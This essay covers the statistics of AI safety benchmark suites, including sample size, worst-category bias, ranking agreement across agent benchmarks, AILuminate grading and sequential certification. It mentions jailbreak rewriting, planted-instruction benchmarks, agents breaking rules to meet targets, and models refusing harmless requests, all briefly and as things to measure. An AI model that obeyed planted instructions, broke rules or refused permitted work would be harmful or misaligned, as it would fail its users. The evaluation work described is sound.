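Suppose a new model's failure rate rises from 10% to 40% in one category and stays at 10% in the other 11. The overall rate rises by 30/12 = 2.5 points, to 12.5%. If the old and new models answer separate sets of 240 items, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, and a test of the overall scores detects the change about 14% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 2,400 items per model.

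Checking each category catches the problem more often than checking the overall score. An evaluator who investigates any category with six or more failures in 20 would catch it 87% of the time. If every category's true failure rate were 10%, this rule would raise a false alarm in 13% of runs. Investigating whenever the whole suite has 30 or more failures gives about as many false alarms but catches the problem only 53% of the time.

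The overall score is better than a category score at detecting small changes that affect every category. A 6-point rise in every category is about the smallest change that can be detected with 240 paired items, and a test with only 20 items would usually miss it.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used a suite of nearly the same size, with 24 prompts for each of 11 hazards. They sent the prompts to eight open-weight models, first unchanged and then rewritten with known techniques for getting round safeguards. The average rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. The rate rose from 1.6% to 16.7% for violent crimes but fell from 20.3% to 17.7% for sexual content. They kept only prompts that had already drawn unsafe responses from at least two of 12 screening models, so these rates don't estimate how often models fail on each hazard in general.

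### The worst category

Reporting the highest category rate avoids hiding a bad category in an average, but it exaggerates. With a true rate of 10%, a category of 20 items has a 4.3% chance of showing five or more failures. The chance that at least one of 12 such categories does so is

1 − 0.957¹² = 41%

In 41% of runs, then, an evaluator would report a worst category with an observed failure rate of 25% or more, even though all categories have the same true failure rate. This is selection bias, because the category with the highest observed rate tends to have had bad luck, whether or not its true rate is also high.

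| Items per category | Average rate of the worst-looking category, if all true rates are 10% |
|---|---|
| 20 | 22% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 240 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 12% |

A model tested on small categories will therefore tend to have a worse "worst category" than an equally safe model tested on large ones.

An ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow for the selection. The Wilson interval for 5 failures in 20 runs from 11.2% to 46.9%, which excludes the true rate of 10%. In this example the 95% interval for the worst-looking category would miss the truth 41% of the time. Clopper–Pearson intervals with a Bonferroni correction for 12 categories would miss it in only 0.5% of runs. (Wilson intervals with the same correction would still miss it in 13%.)

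The cleanest remedy is to test the worst-looking category again on new items and report only the new result. Combining the two rounds keeps part of the bias. With 20 items in each round, the combined rate would average 16%. The retest should also be larger than the first round, since 100 new items would reduce the standard error to 3 points.

An evaluator who can't get new items can estimate the bias by assuming a true rate for each category, simulating thousands of suites from those rates, and measuring how far the highest observed rate exceeds the true rate of the category that produced it. The result depends on the assumed rates. The bias is about 12 points if all the rates are 10%, but only about 2 points if one category is at 40% and the rest are at 10%, because the bad category then has the highest observed rate in more than nine runs out of ten. Subtracting 12 points by default would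 hide a real problem. Partially pooled rates are a better starting point for the simulation than the observed rates, which are more spread out than the true ones.

Small categories also make it hard to tell which category is worst. If one category has a true failure rate of 20% and the other 11 have 10%, the 20% category has the highest observed rate, without a tie, in only about a third of runs.

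### Whether one number measures one thing

An average is easiest to interpret when its parts measure the same underlying tendency. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a factor analysis of 134 models' abilities on eight safety benchmarks to test whether the benchmarks do.

A single factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Replacing the eight results with one general "safety" factor would therefore lose more than half of the variance between models. Two factors scored 0.88 on an index where 0.95 is the usual standard for an acceptable fit, and three scored 0.97.

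On the first factor, refusal strictness, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more requests they should have answered. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two of the refusal benchmarks, had a correlation of 0.89, but their correlations with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises needless refusals, were between −0.67 and −0.77. The second factor, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01).

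The third factor, contextual harm, is less convincing. It combines Health-ORSC, a benchmark of health-related requests, with AdvBench, whose requests are much more like HarmBench's. AdvBench and Health-ORSC were also the only benchmarks of the eight graded by searching responses for set phrases, so the factor may partly reflect the grading method.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that an unweighted average gives extra weight to any behaviour that several benchmarks measure. Five of their eight benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests. If a developer made a model more cautious, and it gained 5 points on each of those five but lost 20 on OR-Bench-Hard, the average would still rise by 0.6 points.

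Every category in the running example consists of requests that the model should refuse, so the overall rate is easier to interpret as a measure of refusal. But it doesn't measure needless refusals, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

### Rankings from different benchmarks

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares how four benchmarks rank the same models. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it reads, and ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to meet a target. Li and colleagues tested 12 models, mostly on 50 items per benchmark, though AgentDojo had 50 items in each of five simulated workspaces.

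Agreement between the four rankings, measured with Kendall's W, was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. GPT-5.4 tied for the lowest failure rate on AgentHarm, 4%, but failed every AgentDojo item.

Li and colleagues describe the rankings as essentially unrelated, but the data don't support a claim that strong. W covers 11 models because one model lacked an AgentHarm result. With four rankings of 11 models, W has to reach about 0.46 to be significant, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.28 between pairs of rankings. The study would probably have detected strong agreement but could easily have missed modest agreement.

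InjecAgent also contributed almost nothing, because ten of the 11 models had no failures on it and the other had one failure in 50. The treatment of such ties affects the result. Giving tied models equal ranks and applying the standard correction to the published scores yields a W of about 0.19 and a p-value of about 0.67. This still shows no sign of agreement, but it is based on three informative benchmarks.

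Some of the rankings may be opposed rather than unrelated. AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench had a rank correlation of −0.53 (p = 0.016), though it was not significant after correction for the six pairs of benchmarks. By contrast, four of AgentDojo's five workspaces ranked the models in similar orders, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92, and HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89. These results suggest that rankings agree when the tests measure similar behaviour. A model's rank for refusing harmful requests is a poor guide to how well it resists planted instructions.

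### Weights as value judgements

When benchmarks disagree, the weights can decide which model scores better overall. GPT-5.4 failed 4% of AgentHarm and 100% of AgentDojo, while Grok 4.20 failed 74% and 40%. With equal weights, GPT-5.4 has the lower average failure rate, 52% against 57%. If AgentDojo gets 60% of the weight, Grok 4.20 has the lower rate, 54% against 62%. The order changes when AgentDojo's weight passes about 54%. More testing can't show which weighting is right, because that depends on whether the person choosing a model worries more about malicious users or about malicious web pages and emails.

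Equal weights are also a judgement, because they imply that a failure on defamation is as bad as one on chemical weapons and that users ask for both equally often. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of pass/fail outcomes. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

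Yu and colleagues propose multiplying each category's failure rate by how often real users make requests in that category. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on AIR-Bench 2024 and request frequencies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column below applies their formula.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Implied failures |
|---|---|---|---|
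| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 in 91,000 queries |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 1 in 15,000 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1 in 650 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 1 in 110 |

The published table has violence well above sexual content, apparently because the failure rate for each was multiplied by the frequency of the other. With or without this apparent swap, the categories differ by a factor of several hundred or more, although all the refusal rates are above 80%. The estimates are rough because a benchmark's prompts are probably more extreme than ordinary queries on the same subject.

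Weighting by frequency alone would make self-harm almost irrelevant, so the weights also need to reflect severity. Frequency weighting can also make the score much noisier. Across these four categories, it would give sexual content 86% of the weight. With 20 items in each category and similar failure rates, the 80 items would be only as informative as 27 equally weighted ones.

The weights should also match the question. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues estimated that one OpenAI model's potential harm in suicide-attempt scenarios was about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5, although both models gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The gap came mostly from assuming that ChatGPT reaches 59% of the teenagers concerned and Claude 3%. The weighted estimate helps a public health agency decide where to act first, but a parent choosing between the two models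 needs the unweighted rates.

### Intervals for ranks

A confidence interval for a score describes one model. A rank also depends on every other model, so it needs its own interval. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) builds one by counting significant differences. If rank 1 is the safest of M models, then

best possible rank = 1 + number of models significantly safer

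worst possible rank = M − number of models significantly less safe

The tests need a correction for multiple comparisons. If only the rank of one model chosen in advance matters, the correction covers just the comparisons with that model. If all the ranks must be right together, it has to cover every pair. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls the results marginal and simultaneous rank sets, respectively. Someone who looks at a leaderboard first and then asks about the winner needs a simultaneous rank set.

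On AgentHarm, ten of the 11 models with complete results failed between 4% and 20% of 50 items, and Grok 4.20 failed 74%. Grok 4.20 differs significantly from all the others, so it ranks 11th. Even the difference between 4% and 20% isn't significant after correction, so each of the other ten could rank anywhere from 1st to 10th. Much of the apparent disagreement between AgentHarm and the other benchmarks could therefore be noise.

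Rank intervals also depend on what counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on the knowledge test MMLU, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every combination of question and wording as a separate observation, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they treated each subject as one observation, the average scores were the same but the intervals overlapped, and three models could each have ranked fourth. The first analysis supports claims about these particular questions, while the second extends to new subjects. A safety suite with 12 hazards has only 12 such observations for generalizing to new hazards, far fewer than the 57 subjects here.

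The bootstrap also works poorly for model ranks. In simulations from *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), when some models were tied, bootstrap rank intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals based on pairwise tests.

### How AILuminate assigns grades

MLCommons avoids exact ranks by sorting systems into AILuminate's five grades. For each language, it keeps the 1,000 official prompts per hazard confidential and offers developers a practice set of the same size. Ghosh and colleagues describe the grading in three steps:

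1. Calculate the percentage of violating responses, once for each hazard and once for all hazards together.
2. Divide it by the same percentage for a reference system.
3. Convert the ratio to a grade.

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses violate the standard |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
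| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times or more |

MLCommons takes the reference from the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, which have openly available weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. The reference is the higher of their two violation rates, both overall and for each hazard, so at least two small open systems always earn a grade of Good or better.

Since each hazard has the same number of prompts, the overall percentage is an equally weighted average. Suppose the reference system fails 5% of prompts in every hazard, and a new system fails 1% in 11 hazards and 15% in the twelfth. The new system's overall failure rate is 2.2%, or 0.43 times the reference system's. Its overall grade is therefore Very Good, even though its grade for the twelfth hazard is Poor. A buyer has to read the hazard grades too in order to see this weakness.

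A system's grade can also change because the reference changed. A system that fails 2% of prompts is Very Good against a reference that fails 5%, but only Good if the reference's failure rate falls to 1.5%. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* therefore describes good grades as a sign of relative safety. Only Excellent has an absolute threshold, and MLCommons reports that none of the 39 systems in a later round reached it.

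The ratio method needs large samples because the failure rates of both the system and the reference are uncertain. If both have a true failure rate of 10% on a hazard, and their failures are independent, the system will get its correct grade of Good more than 99% of the time with 1,000 prompts. With 20 prompts, it would get a Good only about 30% of the time, and in 12% of runs the reference would have no failures, so the ratio would be undefined.

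Maple and colleagues kept the five bands for their jailbreak benchmark and used one fixed reference system. With 264 unmodified prompts, a system can be rated Excellent on the baseline only if it has no violations. Even then, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be 1.1%, eleven times the 0.1% threshold. Maple and colleagues call these prompts the smallest sample in their pipeline and the easiest to enlarge.

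Judge errors add further uncertainty. Dividing by the reference cancels errors that affect both systems equally, but Ghosh and colleagues warn that the remaining error band can span several grades. The hazard grades also classify each violation by its prompt rather than its response, so if a system responds to a defamation prompt with help for a nonviolent crime, the failure counts towards defamation.

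## Planning and reporting a suite

An evaluator can find out that a suite is too small before anyone writes a prompt, by calculating how many items the intended claim needs and comparing that number with the budget.

### From the claim to the number of prompts

The evaluator first writes down a claim and a limit for each category, such as "the model fails on fewer than 1% of privacy requests". Some categories may only need to count toward the overall score, which takes far fewer test items than giving each its own guarantee. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, calculates the difference for a simplified case with equally important categories. Combining 12 separate intervals into one overall verdict makes the error bar at least √12 (about 3.5) times as wide as pooling all the results, so reaching a verdict takes roughly 12 times as many items or more.

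The evaluator next decides what errors are tolerable. A certification test can pass an unsafe model or reject a safe one, so the evaluator has to specify what failure rate would count as safe. With a 1% limit, a model with a 0.1% failure rate has a 74% chance of passing the 299-item test that allows no failures, and a 99% chance of passing the 773-item test that allows up to three.

These are counts of independent items, so a suite with several wordings per scenario needs more prompts. A test that allows no failures needs fewer than the 897 prompts obtained by multiplying 299 by a design effect of 3. The figures below come from the beta-binomial model, with a correlation of 0.5 between wordings and a 5% risk of false certification.

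| Limit on the failure rate | Scenarios with one prompt each | Scenarios with five wordings each | Prompts in those scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 13 | 65 |
| 5% | 59 | 26 | 130 |
| 1% | 299 | 131 | 655 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,312 | 6,560 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | about 131,000 | about 656,000 |

For a 1% limit, 131 scenarios with five wordings each give as much information as 299 scenarios with one wording each. The evaluator writes 168 fewer scenarios but runs more than twice as many prompts. This is often worthwhile because writing scenarios costs more than running prompts, but the saving depends on the assumed correlation between wordings of the same scenario. If all the wordings of a scenario pass or fail together, the suite needs 299 scenarios however many wordings each one has.

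If the judge misses some unsafe responses, the suite needs more scenarios. For a judge that catches 90% of them, with independent misses on different wordings, the number rises from 131 to 138. The budget also has to cover human labeling, both to check the flagged responses and to measure how many unsafe ones the judge misses.

The last step is to decide which categories testing cannot certify. Nobody is likely to write 299,572 independent prompts about biological weapons. For a category like that, Kaur recommends stating outright that clean results cannot certify it at a feasible scale, and naming the other evidence the developer relies on. Some prompts are still worth running because a single reproduced failure would be important, but a few hundred more would not be enough to certify the category, even if every result were clean.

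### Dividing 240 items among 12 categories

Evaluators often have to divide a fixed budget among categories. Suppose results from similar models suggest failure rates of 20% in four categories, 5% in another four and 1% in the last four, which cover the most severe harms.

Equal shares give every category 20 items. Shares by variance give more items to the categories where results vary most, which makes the overall score as precise as possible. If category c has weight w in the score, standard deviation σ and n items, it contributes w²σ²/n² × n to the score's variance, so one more item reduces the variance by about w²σ²/n². The best split makes this reduction the same everywhere, which means

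n_c = N × w_cσ_c / Σ wσ

where N is the total number of items. This is Neyman allocation, a rule from 1934. When items differ in cost, each share is also divided by the square root of the cost, so a category whose items cost four times as much gets half as many.

For shares by severity, suppose the evaluator gives each severe category three times as many items as each of the others.

| Division of 240 items | Items per category at 20%, 5% and 1% | Standard error of the overall rate | Upper limit for a severe category with no failures |
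|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20, 20, 20 | 1.7 points | 13.9% |
| By variance | 33, 18, 9 | 1.5 points | 28.3% |
| By severity | 12, 12, 36 | 2.2 points | 8.0% |

Dividing items among categories by variance improves the precision of the overall score about as much as adding 64 items would, but it takes items from the categories where failures are rare, which here are the severe ones. Giving the severe categories triple weight in the score hardly helps. Their low variance offsets the higher weight, so the formula assigns them 20 items each, the same as an equal split.

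None of the three ways of dividing the items can show that a severe category's failure rate is at most 1%. Even if all 240 items went to one category and produced no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 1.2%. Equal shares are a reasonable default for a suite this small, unless the evaluator can say in advance which categories matter most.

Neyman's rule also needs standard deviations, which are unknown before testing. *Position* (2025), a paper on grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, proposes running a pilot to estimate them for individual questions, then allocating the remaining budget according to the estimates. But a category with a 1% failure rate shows no failures in 82% of 20-item pilots. Its estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the formula gives it no further items. Setting a minimum number of items per category prevents this.

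Without good estimates, adjusting the share of questions sampled from each group gains little. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) sorted the questions in a general-knowledge benchmark into five groups. Sampling equally from each group reduced the squared error by about 9% compared with plain random sampling.

### More items, more judges or more wordings

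Part of the budget can also go to grading each item more than once. Messing used the variance estimates from the AILuminate experiment to predict the standard error of 360 possible designs, and compared each with the number of calls to the judge models it would need. The baseline was 141 items, each graded once by one judge under one wording of the instructions. Using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% but took nine times as many calls. Using five wordings and eight repeats cut it by only a further 3% and took 120 times as many calls as the baseline. For the same number of calls as the baseline, the best designs had fewer items, more judges and a standard error 9% lower.

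That comparison leaves out the cost of writing items, which changes the advice for a small suite. All 50,760 verdicts in the experiment cost about $12. At that price, grading each of 240 responses nine times costs about 50 cents, less than paying an author to write one prompt. An evaluator who already has the items should therefore keep them all and add judges. Extra judges can't make up for too few scenarios, and averaging their verdicts doesn't remove mistakes they share.

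Messing also recommends a pilot. The cheapest version has 30 items, two wordings and three repeats, costs under a dollar and is meant to identify the largest source of variance. But it uses one judge, so it cannot measure disagreement between judges, which was the largest source of variance in Messing's safety data. Any pilot for a safety suite should therefore include a second judge.

### Screening first and retesting with new items

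A two-stage design tests every category on a few items, then retests those that look unsafe on more. Suppose a 5% failure rate is acceptable, 11 categories are at that rate and one is at 20%. The evaluator first runs 20 items in each category. If a category has two or more failures, the evaluator retests it on 100 new items. A category with 11 or more failures in the retest counts as a problem.

The screen flags the bad category 93% of the time, and the retest nearly always confirms it. The screen also flags about three of the 11 acceptable categories on average, but the retests wrongly confirm any of them only 3% of the time. Both rounds together use about 624 items on average. A single round with the same total, using 52 items per category and a cutoff of eight failures, would find the bad category 84% of the time and raise a false alarm 4% of the time.

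*When Scanners Lie* (2026) describes a different second stage for automated red-teaming, in which an independent language model regrades the responses in flagged attack categories. This can correct the first judge's mistakes, but a category that looked bad because of an unlucky choice of prompts will still look bad.

Screening with 20 items works only for common failures. If the limit is 0.1% and a category's true failure rate is 2%, twenty times the limit, the screen will find a failure only about a third of the time. Severe categories with strict limits should be tested with their full number of items from the start, without screening first.

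### Looking at the results early

Evaluators who watch results come in and stop when the answer seems clear raise their false positive rate, because every look is another chance for a false positive. If two models are equally safe and the evaluator tests the difference at the 5% level at five evenly spaced looks, the chance of at least one significant result is 14%. With ten looks it is 19%. Ordinary confidence intervals have the same problem, because their 95% coverage applies to a sample size fixed in advance.

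Group sequential testing, used in clinical trials, sets a stricter significance threshold at each look at the data so that the overall false positive rate stays at 5%. With Pocock's version and five looks, a difference must exceed 2.41 standard errors to be significant, instead of the 1.96 for a single test. This reduces power somewhat if the suite runs to the end, raising the minimum detectable effect for 240 paired items from 6.0 to about 6.7 points.

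*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's method to language-model evaluation, using results from 206 models that process both images and text. Its evaluator can stop when a difference is significant, when a score clearly passes a threshold, when the interval is narrow enough, or when a useful result has become unlikely. Stopping once the 95% interval was within 2.5 points of the score cut the evaluation cost by 80%.

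Those savings come from benchmarks that were much larger than their users needed. Arviv and colleagues start with 600 items and add 100 at a time, so their first analysis uses more than twice as many items as the example suite has. Their method also relies on the normal approximation, which works poorly for rare failures.

Confidence sequences avoid both the fixed schedule and the normal approximation. A confidence sequence gives an interval after each result, with a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true value, so the evaluator can stop at any time. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build these intervals from bets. For each possible score, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets against that score at odds that would be fair if it were true. The interval contains every score for which the gambler has not yet reached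 $20. Hsu and Shekhar also used earlier models' results to choose the most informative questions, but on some datasets picking questions at random worked better.

The same kind of bet can certify a limit. To test whether a model's failure rate is below 1%, let the gambler bet that it is 0.1%:

- A safe response multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009.
- A failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.
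- The model passes when $1 has become $20.

If the true failure rate is 1% or more, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the evaluator checks the results.

| Failures so far | Items needed to pass, checking after every item | Items needed if the evaluator fixes the number of failures in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 332 | 299 |
| 1 | 587 | 473 |
| 2 | 842 | 628 |
| 3 | 1,098 | 773 |

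Each row of the sequential test takes more items than the same row of the fixed test, but the evaluator doesn't have to choose a row beforehand. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes the sequential test after about 445 items on average, and within 842 items 96% of the time. The fixed test that allows three failures always takes 773 items. *agent-risk* (2026) uses a sequential test with similar guarantees to certify that an AI agent's rate of harm is below a limit.

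The choice of bounds matters a great deal when failures are rare. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple bound that is also valid at any stopping time. After n responses, the true rate is within

√( ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n) )

of the observed rate, where δ is the allowed error. With δ = 5% and a limit of 1%, certification takes about 32,300 responses without a failure, nearly a hundred times as many as the bet. The formula allows for the variance of a rate near 50%, which is far too much when almost every response is safe.

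### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance mentions sample size and power but gives no numbers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft describes voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It focuses on capabilities but says many of its practices also apply to other behaviour. In comments on the draft, researchers at Princeton asked NIST to make reliability a separate evaluation objective.

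*Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), builds on NIST's guidance and still links to the draft. It says that the number of items affects statistical power, which evaluators can assess with a power analysis, and recommends balancing power against cost. It also recommends checking automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample. It excludes red-team tests, including automated tests of refusals, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A suite like the 240-item example is therefore outside its scope, as is the interpretation of results.

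The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a requirement on sample size and power. According to Georgetown University's CSET, the European Commission released it on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3 of its safety chapter, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, commits companies to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary lists large enough samples and measurements of statistical significance and power among the ways to show internal validity. These are examples, so a company could use other methods, and the code sets no minimum sample size.

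The code lets a company skip independent external evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a reference model. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on capability benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, within a "negligible margin of error". The code also calls for a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error. The score comparison is a non-inferiority claim, and the company has to choose the margin. With 240 items, the company could rule out only increases of about 6 points or more.

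### What developers and researchers report

Bean and colleagues found in 2025 that only 16% of more than 400 papers on language-model benchmarks used statistical tests. Yu and colleagues write that safety benchmarks typically report a single rate without a confidence interval, and often call it a probability. They suggest calling it an "observed frequency" instead, which readers are less likely to mistake for a rate in real use. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks in their review stated which risks they did not cover. Developers' own documents seem no better, based on the nine that Kaur reviewed.

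*SafeStart* (2026) is an example of good reporting in an ordinary research paper. It studies whether a technique that makes some language models cheaper to run also makes them comply with more harmful requests. It states that each rate comes from 472 requests, tests changes with the exact McNemar test and gives 95% intervals. It applies a Holm correction to its 21 main tests and labels nearly all the others exploratory. A second judge checks the first. Two people also labelled 587 responses without knowing which version of the model had produced each one, and they agreed on 97.3% of them. The researchers reran each unchanged model four times and found that the rate of harmful responses could move by up to 2.75 points, which readers can compare with every reported effect.

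A report should also state the number of responses per prompt, because it can change the main result. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ran the 313 StrongREJECT prompts on a small open model without a safety prompt. With five responses per prompt, 36 prompts (11.5%) produced at least one unsafe response. With 25 responses per prompt, 57 (18.2%) did, although the share of all responses that were unsafe stayed close to 6%.

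Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields to fill in for each harm category and model. The fields include the number of trials and what counts as one, the exact number of failures, the responses per prompt, the correlation within groups, two upper limits (one adjusted for clustering), the smallest difference the test was designed to detect, and the strongest claim the design supports. Kaur's claim that laboratories already hold all the required data is too optimistic. Two of the fields are the test's success rates against models known to be unsafe and models known to be acceptable, and Kaur admits elsewhere that the second is hard to estimate. The template also has no field for the judge's error rates, which can matter more than anything else when failures are rare.

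For a small suite, a shorter form covers the essentials. The form below is filled in for the example's privacy category, assuming the model passed all 20 prompts.

| What to state | Privacy category |
|---|---|
| Claim and population | Fails on fewer than 1% of English requests to expose personal data, of the kind described in the published writing instructions |
| Items | 20 prompts from 20 scenarios, with one response each at the default temperature |
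| Result | 0 failures |
| Grading | One judge model under a published rule, which caught 90 of 100 unsafe responses in a labelled sample; a person reread every flag |
| Uncertainty | 95% upper limit of 13.9%, or 15.5% after allowing for the judge's misses |
| Other tests | One of 12 categories; for limits that hold in all 12 together, 26.6% after the same allowance |
| Risk of false certification | A model that fails on 1% of requests would get this result at least 82% of the time |
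| What the result supports | A failure rate below about 16%, which is not enough for the 1% claim |

A developer can add a file with one line per response, giving the category, a scenario number, a prompt number and the verdict. For 240 prompts the file is small, and it needn't reveal any dangerous text. Readers can then group the results by scenario, run a paired comparison with another model tested on the same prompts, or apply their own correction for the number of categories.
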